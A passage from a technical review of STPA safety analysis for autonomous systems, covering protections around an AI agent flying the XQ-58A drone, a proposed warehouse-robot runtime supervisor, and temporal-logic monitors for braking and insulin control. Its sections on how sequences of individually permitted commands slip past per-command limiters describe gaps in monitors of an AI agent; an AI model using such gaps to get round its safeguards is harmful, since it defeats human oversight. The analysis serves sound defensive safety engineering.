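Taken strictly, the assumption that the agent could do anything also means that the analysis cannot rely on the agent's own safeguards. The agent could depart from what it learned in training, and it could fail to disable itself unless the self-disabling function is separate software that the network cannot affect. The analysis can then rely only on the aircraft's mechanisms and the people, where Bowers and Thomas found the gaps.

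### Permitted commands that add up to a dangerous manoeuvre

The command limiters checked each command separately, without accounting for how commands combine or what the agent had commanded a moment earlier, so they could let through a series of control inputs that swung the aircraft further and further.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the limiters allow a roll rate of up to 30 degrees per second in either direction, and the drone responds at once. It starts with its wings level, and the agent gives full commands of alternating sign, each one second longer than the last:

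| Roll-rate command | Duration | Bank angle at the end |
|---|---|---|
| +30 degrees per second | 1 second | 30 degrees |
| −30 degrees per second | 2 seconds | −30 degrees |
| +30 degrees per second | 3 seconds | 60 degrees |
| −30 degrees per second | 4 seconds | −60 degrees |

Every command is within the limit, so the limiters change nothing. The sequence takes ten seconds, and a fifth command of five seconds would roll the drone to 90 degrees. The envelope trips would act only once the drone had lost enough speed or height from rolling to break a limit.

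A limit on bank angle would only partly solve the problem. Even if the drone could bank no further than 45 degrees, the agent could still rock it from side to side indefinitely. To detect this pattern, a monitor needs a record of recent commands or movements.

Combinations are dangerous for a different reason. An airframe can usually bear less load while rolling than in a straight pull. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the drone can take 5 g in a straight pull but only 4 g while rolling at full rate. Limiters set at 5 g and 30 degrees per second would allow both at once and overload the structure. Lowering the load limit to 4 g would prevent this, but would also block safe straight pulls between 4 g and 5 g.

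Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres. It would have to evaluate the commands together and over time. According to the abstract of their 2023 conference paper, printed in MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, the team created new mitigations for this gap after STPA identified it.

### A trip that nobody could safely try out

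Testers would normally want to see an envelope trip work before relying on it. On the XQ-58A, they could not easily change the speeds and altitudes at which the trip would disable the agent, so the only way to trigger it in flight was to fly the drone at the real limits, which the trip was meant to prevent.

Adjustable limits make the test simple. If the real altitude floor is 5,000 feet, the team could set a temporary floor of 15,000 feet, let the agent descend through it and confirm that the trip disables the agent. If the trip failed, the remote pilot would still have 10,000 feet to recover. The Guardrails flights on the VISTA also used an artificial floor.

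The inflexible limits also caused problems outside such tests. Flight testers often start within a cleared envelope, a range of speeds and altitudes approved for the test, and widen it as they gain confidence. According to the 2023 abstract, the drone's original mechanisms could not easily be adapted to enforce the cleared envelope, so the test needed a new protection mechanism.

Bowers and Thomas recommended flexible limits and asked that testers take part in the design earlier. But with flexible limits, somebody can enter the wrong number or forget to restore the real limit after a trial, so an adjustable trip would need a validity check like the one for the geofence in Have Leash.

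### Who is flying the drone

The remote pilot could see whether autonomy mode was on, but had no direct indication of what the agent was doing or whether it had control. The control structure includes a yes-or-no signal showing whether the agent had control, but this apparently went to the autonomy operator. If so, the remote pilot would have had to learn by voice whether the agent was flying the aircraft.

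The remote pilot can be mistaken about who is flying the drone in two ways. If autonomy mode is on but the agent has not taken control, the pilot may assume the agent is flying and give no commands. In STPA terms, the unsafe control action is that the remote pilot does not provide flight commands when the agent is not in control. The pilot may also believe that the agent has given up control and start to fly while the flight computer is still following the agent's commands. The abstract describes scenarios of confused control as potentially catastrophic.

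The analysis recommended giving the remote pilot an unambiguous indication of the agent's status. The mode display could mislead a person without being faulty, like the landing confirmation in the carrier example.

The abstract also reports that the scripted transition manoeuvre, which was meant to make the return to human control safe, introduced unforeseen risks. The manoeuvre's design suggests what some of these might be. If a trip disables the agent because the drone is flying too slowly, the manoeuvre steadies the drone at that same speed, so the remote pilot receives a drone that is still too slow. The manoeuvre also has no information about other aircraft, so it could level the drone into the path of the chase aircraft.

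### What the black box leaves out

Bowers and Thomas could not say which dangerous commands the agent was likely to give, or under what conditions. A widening series of rolls might be a common fault of these agents or might never occur. The analysis treats both possibilities the same way, which is appropriate for designing a protection but does not show developers what to change in the network or test teams which trials deserve the most caution.

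Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) address this in *RL-STPA*, a different adaptation of the method. They keep the losses, hazards and UCAs but look for loss scenarios by experiment. They divide a mission into phases, fly the trained network through each one in simulation, and add disturbances such as wind or sensor noise to see where it fails. They use the results to limit where the network may operate and to change its training.

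Their example was a small simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. Its network had learned the whole mission over 20 million time steps. The researchers then tested how well it got past an obstacle as the wind increased:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Most of the failures in the 9 m/s wind came from steering away too weakly or too strongly. The researchers concluded that the training had included too little wind. They added stages of 3 million time steps each, with progressively stronger wind, and increased the penalty for coming too close to obstacles. A black-box analysis could not have produced that advice. They have not reported how the retrained network performed, so the part of the method that would most help developers is still only a proposal.

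They also set a generous operating limit, judging the network safe in winds up to 4.5 m/s, where it failed in 5% of trials. Even in still air, where every trial counted as a success, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres required by the analysis's own safety constraint. They ran only 20 trials in still air, and a network that failed one time in seven would have about a 5% chance of passing all of them.

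Senczyszyn and colleagues also acknowledge that they can find correlations between conditions and failures but have little understanding of the causes inside the network. Rare failures may not appear in their tests. A team could use this method to improve the agent and choose its test conditions while still assuming, as Bowers and Thomas did, that the agent might do anything in flight.

### Procedures in place of redesign

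The STPA sessions came after the conventional airworthiness and safety assessments, when the design was already fixed. Bowers and Thomas write that some of the problems therefore required "band-aids". The test team could add or change procedures, but they found this tended to be heavy-handed.

During design, an engineer could have guarded against the widening rolls by having the limiters also check recent commands. Once the design is fixed, the team might instead tell the remote pilot to disable the agent as soon as the drone rolls back and forth twice. The pilot then has to notice the pattern from the ground and react within seconds, over a radio link. A cautious pilot will also end some harmless trials. Worse, the procedure depends on knowing whether the agent is flying, which the remote pilot had no way to tell.

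If the software had been changed so late, engineers would have had to repeat at least some of the assessments they had just completed, and the separate programmes behind the aircraft and the agents would have had to agree on the change. The test team can introduce a new procedure on its own.

McCafferty and Bumgardner had the same problem with their remotely piloted model Airbus. They observe that flight testers often arrive too late to affect the design and must prevent hazards in other ways. Because their design was fixed and their budget was limited, they left out many of the aircraft's internal commands and concentrated on those the test team could influence. They still analysed 33 control actions and found 73 UCAs. But narrowing the analysis also favours procedures over design changes, because analysts who examine only broad commands such as "roll" may not find anything more specific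 to change.

The abstract mentions mitigations for the XQ-58A itself and for its automatic runtime assurance as well as for the crew, so not every result was a procedure. Bowers and Thomas still recommend applying STPA during design. They judged that the protections were effective but imperfect, and that the drone's own mechanisms would not have prevented every likely problem.

The analysis took only 11 days over three sessions, including training. Bowers and Thomas recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis, preferably in person and with operators and system experts present. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, a talk on auditing STPA projects, Thomas and Young (2026) present the XQ-58A work as a success that took "about 1-2 weeks".

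They contrast it with a government project that had spent several years applying STPA to an information system. Auditors compared that project with J3307, an industry standard for STPA published in March 2025, and found that it had not addressed 57 of the standard's 70 items at all. The engineers were capable, but had no formal training in STPA and no experienced person to guide them. The contrast is better evidence about the value of training than about the method, because the two projects examined very different systems and Thomas, who helped develop STPA, took part in the successful one.

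### Flight tests since then

Bowers's squadron has since moved on to F-16s that AI agents can fly, in a programme called VENOM. According to the Air Force Materiel Command report *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, the modified aircraft first flew in June 2026 and first flew under an agent's control in July. A pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent.

The squadron's published accounts of VENOM do not mention STPA, but the engineers preparing for those flights made a similar assumption about the agent. King reports in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* that they planned to use an F-16 simulator to confirm that the autonomy could not exceed its limits "regardless of the commands given to it". To meet that standard, they would have to try sequences and combinations of commands, since the XQ-58A's limiters would have passed a test that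 tried one command at a time.

Andrew van Timmeren of the defence company Anduril also suggested filtering commands between the agent and the aircraft, during a conference panel reported in Aerospace America's *Global Panel Addresses Tough Questions as Collaborative AI-Enabled Aircraft Programs Advance*. He said that assessors still rate the airworthiness risk of nearly all such uncrewed aircraft as high, and he expected this to continue until somebody writes new criteria for them.

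Recent STPA research has focused more on confusion between people and agents. *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, including Hobbs, 2025) uses a version of the method extended to coordination between controllers. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applies the same extension to a Norwegian programme, also called Valkyrie but unrelated to the XQ-58A, in which operators work with several drones at once. Observers found unclear roles and mismatched intentions between the operators and the autonomous agents, so a display showing who is in control may not be enough when several people and several agents share the work.

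## A warehouse robot: designing the supervisor from the analysis

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) uses STPA to work out what a runtime supervisor would have to do for a warehouse robot that doesn't yet have one. Bowers and Thomas, by contrast, analysed protections that others had already built. Gianpiero Negri, who heads the robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, presented the proposal at MIT's STAMP workshop in March 2026 as a framework still in development.

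On this robot, the neural network combines laser and camera data into a "world state", a picture of what is around the robot, while a conventional path planner and motion controller do the driving. In the aircraft cases, the network chose the commands itself. If the robot's network fails to detect a person, the motion controller will drive at full speed down an aisle that is empty in the world state. A monitor that only checked the command against the world state would find nothing wrong.

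### The robot before the supervisor

The robot carries stock between storage and picking stations at up to 2 metres per second, day and night, in a space it shares with workers. A laser scanner measures distances in all directions around it, and a forward-facing camera records colour and depth. Both update 30 times a second. The robot's existing safety logic has only two settings, normal operation and emergency stop. The human operator receives periodic logs.

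Negri argues that older safety standards assume designers can specify a machine's behaviour in advance, list its possible faults, and validate it once. None of these assumptions holds for learning systems in fleets of a million or more robots.

The analysis also assumes that the baseline robot cannot detect unfamiliar inputs or gradual changes in its data, adjust its speed to the risk, show the operator how well the network is performing, or guarantee that safety commands arrive. The finished supervisor adds almost exactly these five functions. The analysis therefore justifies each one, but it is weak evidence that STPA would have led an engineer to them unprompted.

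Negri lists three losses: a worker's injury or death (L-1), damage to the warehouse or its equipment (L-2), and mission failure or downtime (L-3). Each hazard has one safety constraint:

| Hazard | Losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1. The robot touches a worker or comes very close to one | L-1 | SLC-1: it must stay farther than its braking distance from any person at all times |
| H-2. The robot moves at speed near people | L-1 | SLC-2: it must not exceed 1.0 m/s within 2 metres of a person, or 0.5 m/s within 1 metre |
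| H-3. The robot is stuck, or is somewhere it is not allowed to be | All three | SLC-3: it must not enter or remain in a restricted zone, and must always be able to move in normal operation |

SLC-2 is easy to test because it specifies speeds and distances. H-3 is more awkward because it combines two states that call for opposite responses. Stopping a robot keeps it out of a restricted zone but leaves it unable to move. The three hazards also don't cover a robot that hits a shelf in an ordinary aisle, which causes L-2.

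### A worker in a yellow vest

Negri derives nine UCAs and nine loss scenarios. One scenario begins with workers in yellow vests, which the network's training data did not represent properly. It leads to an injury as follows:

1. The network receives an input unlike its training data and gives a wrong classification with high confidence (UCA-9).
2. The motion controller's process model contains no person within braking distance, so it gives no stop command (UCA-1).
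3. The robot reaches the worker (H-1), who may be injured or killed (L-1).

No component has failed in this scenario. The network's confidence score is high, so it cannot serve as the warning, and the supervisor needs a separate test for unfamiliar inputs. SR-3, the requirement that addresses this scenario most directly, requires the robot to slow to 0.5 m/s when such a test raises an alarm.

Slowing from 2 m/s to 0.5 m/s gives the worker four times as long to step aside and cuts the robot's kinetic energy to one sixteenth, even if the network still does not recognise the worker.

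Other scenarios lead to the same missing stop command. In one, a second robot passes in front and blocks the laser for 67 milliseconds, about two scans, while someone steps into the blind spot. In another, the laser's signal slowly weakens without triggering an alarm. Negri does not say whether the figures in these scenarios come from measurements.

Like some of the UCAs in Have Leash, UCA-9 applies to feedback rather than to a command. This is useful here because it gives the network's errors a separate row.

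### Fifty robots and a late stop

The second chain starts with a business decision to run 50 robots in the warehouse, when designers had planned for 20. Latency, the delay between sensing and response, rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds, although every part still works. The motion controller then gives its stop command too late (UCA-2), which leads to hazard H-1 and loss L-1.

Negri does not explain why adding robots would slow the computer that each robot carries. The neural network may have more moving objects to process, or the robots may be competing for radio capacity. Mayank Jha, another Amazon Robotics speaker, works on the same kind of problem. SAM, a management society, announced a 2026 talk by Jha on assurance for groups of robots whose interactions cause trouble even when each robot operates correctly.

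Suppose the robot brakes at 2 m/s², an illustrative figure. From 2 m/s, it needs v²/(2a) = 4/4 = 1 metre to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes come on, which is about 4 centimetres with a 22-millisecond delay and 36 centimetres with a 180-millisecond delay. If the robot brakes for anyone within 1.2 metres, it stops 16 centimetres short of a stationary person with the shorter delay but hits the person at 0.8 m/s with the longer one.

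SR-1 is meant to prevent this. It requires that, once a person is detected within braking distance, a stop command follow within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases and within 150 milliseconds in every case. But UCA-2 gives 150 milliseconds as an example of an unsafe delay. At full speed, the robot travels 0.3 metres in that time.

The trigger is a bigger problem than the deadline. Once a person is within braking distance, braking can no longer prevent contact unless the person moves. In the example, the robot would not respond until the person was 1 metre away, and would then need 1.2 metres to stop even if it met the 100-millisecond target. In barrier-function terms, SR-1 triggers braking only once h is negative. A safer trigger distance would be the braking distance plus the distance travelled during the longest possible delay and a margin. Negri may use "braking distance" to mean a larger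 protective zone that includes both additions, but does not define the term.

Negri also says the baseline robot already meets SR-1 because it has dedicated real-time hardware. Yet the baseline robot's latency reaches 180 milliseconds. Both can be true only if the delay occurs in perception and SR-1's time limit starts when perception reports a person. In that case, the motion controller can always meet SR-1, but SR-1 does not limit the delay that caused the accident.

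The operating conditions permit at most 40 robots per zone, so 50 in one zone would break the limit, but none of the eight requirements requires anyone to enforce it. Enforcing it would not be enough either, because latency would be about 127 milliseconds at 40 robots if it rose linearly between Negri's two figures. In a separate scenario, latency reaches 116 milliseconds with only 8 robots and 15 people in view, and again every component is within its specification.

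A supervisor could lower the speed limit as latency rises. In the worked example, a robot with a delay of 180 milliseconds could still stop within 1.2 metres if it drove at 1.85 m/s instead of 2 m/s. The proposed supervisor monitors latency but has no required response when latency becomes too high.

### From eight requirements to three parts

The supervisor sits between the human operator and the robot's navigation system. Its monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs, drift, delay and failing sensors. Its decision engine chooses a response, and its state predictor runs a virtual model of the robot forward to estimate what risk lies ahead. Negri assigns the requirements to these parts, or to the existing robot, as follows:

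| Requirement | Target | Part responsible |
|---|---|---|
| SR-1. Stop for a person within braking distance | Within 100 ms in 95% of cases; never over 150 ms | Existing motion controller |
| SR-2. Detect hazards throughout the intended operating conditions | At least 98% of 50,000 scenarios | Existing perception network |
| SR-3. Slow to 0.5 m/s on unfamiliar input, drift or degradation | Within 2 seconds in every fault-injection test | Monitor and decision engine |
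| SR-4. Keep detecting people when one type of sensor fails | At least 99% of such scenarios | Monitor and decision engine |
| SR-5. Intervene effectively without creating new hazards | At least 95% success; new hazards in under 2% | State predictor and monitor |
| SR-6. Confirm each safety command within 10 ms, or repeat it up to three times | Every command delivered within 50 ms | Decision engine |
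| SR-7. Keep the robot's estimated position within 0.2 metres and its speed within 0.1 m/s | Position error under 0.2 metres 99% of the time | Monitor and decision engine |
| SR-8. Show the operator live performance figures, and investigate within 24 hours if one worsens by more than 5% | Every event documented | Monitor |

The decision engine can change the robot's operating mode, reduce its speed or order an emergency stop. Negri counts three responses in one place and four levels in another; the fourth may be normal operation. This is a looser form of runtime assurance than the aircraft filters because it does not calculate the smallest safe change to a command. Unlike the baseline, though, it gives the robot an option between full speed and a complete stop.

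SR-6 comes from a scenario in which radio interference blocks an emergency stop command. The baseline uses UDP, a protocol that sends messages without checking that they arrive, so the loss goes undetected. Under the new protocol, the robot has 10 milliseconds to acknowledge a command before the decision engine sends it again. The first message and three repeats, at 10 milliseconds each, take 40 milliseconds, which is within the 50-millisecond limit.

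Interference that lasts longer than that would block all four messages. Repeating a message cannot guarantee delivery over a jammed channel, so the robot also needs to stop by itself when it loses contact. A watchdog, a timer that trips when messages stop arriving, normally does this. In Negri's scenario the watchdog does not trip, and none of the requirements addresses that failure.

### What the targets would allow

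SR-3 gives the robot two seconds to slow down. A robot at full speed that braked at the last moment would travel almost 4 metres in that time, and one that slowed evenly would still travel 2.5 metres. SLC-2 applies within 2 metres of a person, so a robot could meet SR-3 and still violate SLC-2, the constraint that SR-3 is supposed to enforce. The two seconds start when the monitor finds a fault in perception, when the robot cannot reliably detect whether anyone is near.

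SR-2's 98% threshold allows 1,000 misses in 50,000 scenarios. The share of workers who go undetected may be lower than 2%, because the scenarios may be unusually hard and a network that misses a person in one camera frame may find them in the next. But the average can hide a dangerous pattern. If 1,000 of the scenarios contained yellow vests, the network could miss the person in every one of them and still pass. A separate minimum detection rate for each operating condition would prevent this.

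Negri credits the baseline with meeting SR-2 through extensive training. This conflicts with one of the loss scenarios, in which new lighting reduces the network's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. If accuracy and hazard detection are comparable measures, the network would then miss 4,150 of the 50,000 scenarios. The robot's operating conditions specify the brightness of the light but not its colour, so the change from 4,000 to 5,500 kelvin would still fall within them. Even if training satisfies SR-2 at the time of the test, the robot depends on the monitor to keep satisfying it afterwards.

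The monitor would have trouble measuring the decline directly. To count the people the network missed, it needs another source that detected them, such as a second sensor or a person reviewing recordings. The threshold in SR-8 is also loose. Detection could fall from 98% to 93.5%, with more than three times as many misses as SR-2 allows, without triggering an investigation.

Some targets are inconsistent with each other or with the wording of their own requirements. SR-4 requires at least 99% detection after a sensor has failed, while SR-2 requires only 98% with all sensors working. SR-5 forbids new hazards in its description, but its target allows them in almost 2% of interventions. With a million robots and one intervention per robot per day, that could be nearly 20,000 new hazards daily. SR-7 limits position error "at all times" but allows a larger error 1% of the time, or about 14 minutes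 a day for a robot that runs continuously.

### Links that lead to the wrong place

Negri's tables break the chain from loss to requirement in several places:

- **The crowded scene.** Negri writes that the latency of 116 milliseconds violates SLC-3, the constraint on restricted zones and blocked robots. A late stop for a person belongs under SLC-1. The label may be left over from an earlier numbering.
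- **The confident mistake.** UCA-9 leads to H-1 in the list of UCAs, but the traceability table files it under H-3. SR-3, which responds to unfamiliar inputs, does not list UCA-9 among the actions it addresses.
- **The lost emergency stop.** Negri connects this scenario to UCA-7, in which the path planner fails to reroute a robot around a restricted zone. SR-6, the requirement for acknowledged commands, addresses UCA-1 and UCA-2 instead.
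- **The stale map.** UCA-7 itself arises because the robot's map is out of date, but no scenario explains how that happens. The only requirement listed against it is SR-8, and an investigation within 24 hours will not keep a robot out of a restricted zone.

The most serious gap concerns people who are nearby and in plain view. UCA-5 and UCA-6 describe a robot that does not slow enough within 2 metres of a person. Negri answers both with SR-3, which depends on the health of the perception system, not on how close anyone is. With the braking figure used earlier, a fully working robot could pass 1.5 metres from a worker at 2 m/s. This would violate SLC-2 but none of the eight requirements. SLC-2 already contains the missing rule, which designers could add to the decision engine almost word for word.

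The tables made these mistakes easy to find, and correcting them is simple. The mistakes matter because Negri cites the same traceability as a way to meet the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems.

### Hazards that the supervisor adds

Negri applies STPA to the baseline and then adds a controller that can take actions the baseline could not. The published analysis does not repeat STPA with the new controller included. SR-5 addresses the harm that interventions can cause, but it sets a rate for new hazards without identifying any.

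A stop can be one of them. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes an independent safety system for robots, which researchers tested in a nuclear inspection scenario on one requirement, that the robot stop when too close to an obstacle. The paper points out that a robot may stop in a hazardous place, so engineers have to define safe states for each environment. In the warehouse, a supervisor that stops a robot inside a restricted zone leaves it where SLC-3 forbids it to remain. A robot that stops across an emergency exit creates a danger that the hazard list covers only as a stuck robot.

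Restarting can also be hazardous. In UCA-4, the robot starts moving again because the network's confidence has recovered, although a person is still 0.8 metres away. This can happen at more points when the supervisor has several levels of response, and SR-5 does not specify when the robot may resume.

*Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) describes a stricter supervisor with four modes: run, warning, brake and safe return. After braking, it latches and sends the robot to a fixed inspection site instead of resuming the task. This largely rules out UCA-4 but would take a working warehouse robot out of service after every alarm. A compromise would be to resume only after a sensor that does not depend on the network has confirmed that the area is clear.

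The acknowledged commands create a smaller danger. If the decision engine repeats a "resume" command because the first acknowledgement was lost, the repeat could arrive after a new "stop". The robot would need numbered commands so it could discard the outdated "resume".

The supervisor could also share the network's mistakes. Negri does not say whether the state predictor builds its virtual model from the sensors or from the network's world state. If it uses the world state, the worker in the yellow vest will be missing from the virtual model too, and the forecast will show a clear aisle. Runtime assurance normally prohibits monitors from using machine-learning outputs, but *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which a monitor can use them and still keep its safety guarantee. Negri's proposal has no comparable conditions.

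Finally, one cause can affect the whole fleet. New lights throughout a building could make every monitor report drift on the same day and slow every robot to a quarter of its top speed. This would first cause downtime, but managers under pressure to restore deliveries might then raise the alarm threshold, much as pilots might switch off Auto GCAS after a false pull-up. An STPA of the supervisor would therefore need to include whoever can change its settings.

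### Planned trials

Negri concludes that the design satisfies all eight requirements and that preliminary validation demonstrates its feasibility. The same presentation lists the STPA, the design and the simulations as work in progress and gives no test results, so "satisfies" can mean only that each requirement has some part of the design assigned to it.

The plan begins with at least 10,000 simulated scenarios, a fifth of the number in SR-2's acceptance test. Ten robots would then run for 30 days under controlled conditions, followed by 120 robots for at least six months. As of March 2026, neither trial had a date, and Amazon does not appear to have published results from either since.

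Each requirement can be tested by a suitable method. Engineers would inject faults to test SR-3, disable sensors for SR-4, stress the radio link for SR-6 and compare estimated positions with true ones for SR-7. The trials are less suited to the two scenarios that develop slowly or at scale. A 30-day pilot is too short to show a three-month decline in accuracy, although the longer trial could. Ten robots cannot reproduce the delays that occur with 50. Even 120 robots would only fill three zones to the limit of 40 each, so testers would have to exceed the limit deliberately or simulate the extra load.

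The pilot would also provide little direct evidence about injuries. Ten robots running continuously for 30 days would log 7,200 robot-hours. If nobody were hurt, testers could be 95% confident only that injuries occur less than about once every 2,400 robot-hours. At that upper limit, a fleet of 1,000 robots running continuously would still cause about ten injuries a day. The pilot would be more useful for measuring delays, false alarms and failed interventions, which should be far more common.

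### ISO/IEC TS 22440

Negri compared the supervisor with several standards, including ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI and functional safety. Functional safety covers systems that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as emergency stops. Negri expected the specification to be published in 2026 and judged that the supervisor's continuous monitoring, graduated responses and runtime validation would fit it.

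The specification has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples of application. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024, and ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* listed all three as under development in November 2025. ISO/IEC recorded the third part as a committee draft, a stage well before publication, with a comment period that closed in April 2026. Nobody could therefore have certified the robot against a final text when Negri presented the proposal.

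In *Artificial intelligence*, its entry for the first part, the German standards body DIN gives the scope as AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI, and AI that helps engineers design or verify safety functions. The warehouse robot's network detects the people for whom the robot must stop, so it is AI inside a safety function. The supervisor guards that network, but it counts as conventional only if its own detectors are not learned. An engineer would have to settle whether they are learned before knowing which requirements apply.

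BSI, the British standards body, says the new specification is needed because existing general standards for functional safety do not fully cover AI, and it names autonomous mobile robots in that explanation. The specification will supplement those standards. ISO 3691-4 already sets rules for the vehicle itself. It covers driverless industrial trucks and, according to Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety*, lists the autonomous mobile robot as an example.

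The specification builds on ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which describes risks and available methods. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), a commentary on that report, Ladkin calls it an open question how engineers can verify and validate machine-learning components in safety-critical uses.

Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025) that people sometimes put data into a system and "cheer if it showed nice behaviour". According to Kindermann, the working group, which was about to meet in Sydney, was moving towards asking AI developers for managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the safety concept is valid. Negri's tables are a start on the requirements, and the proof would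 have to come from the trials.

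## Emergency braking and insulin delivery: monitors derived from unsafe control actions

To build a monitor from a UCA, engineers must translate the UCA from a sentence into a condition that a computer can check in every cycle. Two research groups have done this, one for automatic emergency braking in cars and the other for insulin delivery to people with diabetes, and both tested their monitors in simulation. Neither controller was a neural network, but much of the method would carry over to one because the rules mostly check whether a command is safe in its context and need no access to the controller's internals.

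### Writing a UCA as a formula

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added symbols for time. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, use linear temporal logic, which treats time as a series of steps, such as the cycles of a controller:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬p | p is false |
| p ∧ q | p and q are both true |
| p → q | if p is true, so is q |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step |
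| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| X p | p is true at the next step |

They give a formula to rule out each type of unsafe control action (UCA). Here a means the controller sends the command, and c means the context holds. In the first row, c is a context in which the command is dangerous, and in the other rows it is one in which the command is needed.

| UCA | Formula that rules it out |
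|---|---|
| The command is given in the wrong context | G(c → ¬a) |
| It comes too early | G((¬c ∧ X c) → ¬a) |
| It comes too late | G(¬c → X(c → a)), with c → a at the first step |
| It goes on too long | G((c ∧ a) → X(¬c → ¬a)) |
| It stops too soon | G((c ∧ a) → X(¬a → ¬c)) |

An unsafe control action of the form "does not provide" is harder to translate into a monitor because it has two meanings. The controller may have to send the command at every step while the context lasts, as with braking, or only once, as with a warning chime. If the analyst writes only "does not provide", the programmer has to decide which is meant. Petzold and von Hanxleden choose the second meaning because the first also rules out starting late and stopping early.

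These formulas were meant for checking a model of the software before it runs. A monitor has a harder task because it has no access to future states. It can apply the "too early" formula only one step late, once the context has begun and the premature command has gone out. It can never report a violation of an F without a deadline, because the command might still come. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states more generally that some verified properties cannot be monitored, including some that depend on future behaviour or hidden physical states.

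A deadline solves part of the problem. Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities and clock time, so F with the subscript [0, 10 min] means "within ten minutes". After ten minutes, the monitor can determine whether the controller has complied.

### Three kinds of monitor in a braking system

Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) used a simplified simulation of automatic emergency braking (AEB) in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*. The controller uses conventional logic throughout. It combines radar and camera data to calculate how soon the car will hit whatever is in front of it. It first warns the driver, then brakes partially in two stages, then fully. It also sends a status signal, from 0 to 3, so that a separate speed controller will release the throttle.

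The route from the analysis to a monitor can be followed through one case. The hazard is an unsafe distance to the object ahead. In UCA 6, the AEB controller brakes without updating its status signal. The loss scenario is that the speed controller, which still has a status of 0, keeps accelerating against the brakes. This gives a constraint on one component, that the status must change when braking begins, and the constraint becomes a formula:

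Happens(Deceleration > D_safe, T) ⇒ HoldsAt(AEBstatus ≠ 0, T).

The notation is event calculus, another logic of time. The formula means that if deceleration exceeds D_safe at time T, the status must not be 0 at T.

Gautham and colleagues place monitors where the causes arise. Data monitors check sensor readings and the signals to actuators. Network monitors check the messages between components, for example by checking that the gap between two packets stays below a limit. Functional monitors check that a component does its job, as in the formula above.

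They then injected faults to create two of the loss scenarios. In one, they corrupted the status signal. The distance to the object ahead fell to 1.9 metres after four seconds, below the required minimum of 2.4. The functional monitor at the AEB controller detected the fault well before that. The monitor at the speed controller did not, because the speed controller was responding correctly to the status it received. The network monitor also missed it, because the messages arrived on time.

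In the other test, an attacker's messages on the car's internal network delayed the distance and speed data sent to the AEB controller. The network monitor detected this first. A functional monitor detected it later, using a rule that the car must be slowing down whenever the time to collision is shorter than the time the car needs to stop.

Gautham and colleagues plot both detections and describe them as "much earlier" than the hazard or the other monitor, but they give no lead times in seconds and no rates of misses or false alarms. Two scenarios are too few to estimate such rates. The monitors only detect, and nothing in the tests brakes the car in response, so the work lacks the intervention that a runtime assurance system also needs.

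Some of the rules are not yet reliable. The packet rule measures the gap between two arrivals, so the monitor also needs a timer to detect when the second packet never comes. The status rule works if "deceleration" means the braking that the AEB commands, but if it means the car's measured deceleration, a driver who brakes hard will set off the alarm. The UCA table also mistakenly links failing to brake before an imminent collision only to "inappropriate speed", and not to the hazard of an unsafe distance.

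A neural network could replace the AEB controller without much change to these monitors. The packet rule concerns the wiring, and the rule about slowing down applies to anything that operates the brakes. The status rule would still apply if the network, or software around it, sent the same signal.

### How late a braking alarm can come

The rule about slowing down has a built-in margin. For example, a car that is heading for a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. The time to collision is also 2.5 seconds when the obstacle is 50 metres away, so the rule starts to apply with 25 metres to spare, or 1.25 seconds at that speed. If full braking begins within that time, the car stops short of the obstacle.

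Delayed data reduce the margin. If a distance reading is half a second old, the car is 10 metres closer than the rule assumes, and only 0.75 seconds remain. This is one reason to monitor the network directly, since its delays also slow the functional monitor.

An automatic system can respond within a second, which is often too short for a driver. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) reports simulations in which drivers were the only protection and took between 1 and 3.5 seconds to react. When the fault altered the curve the car was meant to follow, the fastest drivers prevented 77.5% of accidents and the slowest 40%. The difference was smaller with false distance readings, at 53% and 42%. Even the full set of safety mechanisms prevented at most 53% of the accidents caused by attacks on lane centring.

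### One insulin rule, step by step

An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller that sets a new dose every five minutes. Too little insulin lets blood glucose rise above 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and too much pushes it below 70, which is more immediately dangerous. The controller also estimates the insulin on board, the amount from earlier doses that is still active.

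Xugui Zhou, Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues have developed monitors for these systems since 2021. The controllers they tested, OpenAPS and Basal-Bolus, are conventional programs. One of their rules shows how a UCA becomes something a monitor can run:

1. The context is that glucose (BG) is above its target (BGT) and rising, while insulin on board (IOB) is low and falling. With a prime for the rate of change, this is BG > BGT ∧ BG′ > 0 ∧ IOB < β₁ ∧ IOB′ < 0.
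2. The command is to decrease insulin. The UCA is therefore that the controller decreases insulin in this context, which leads to high blood glucose.
3. The formula that rules it out is G(context → ¬decrease).
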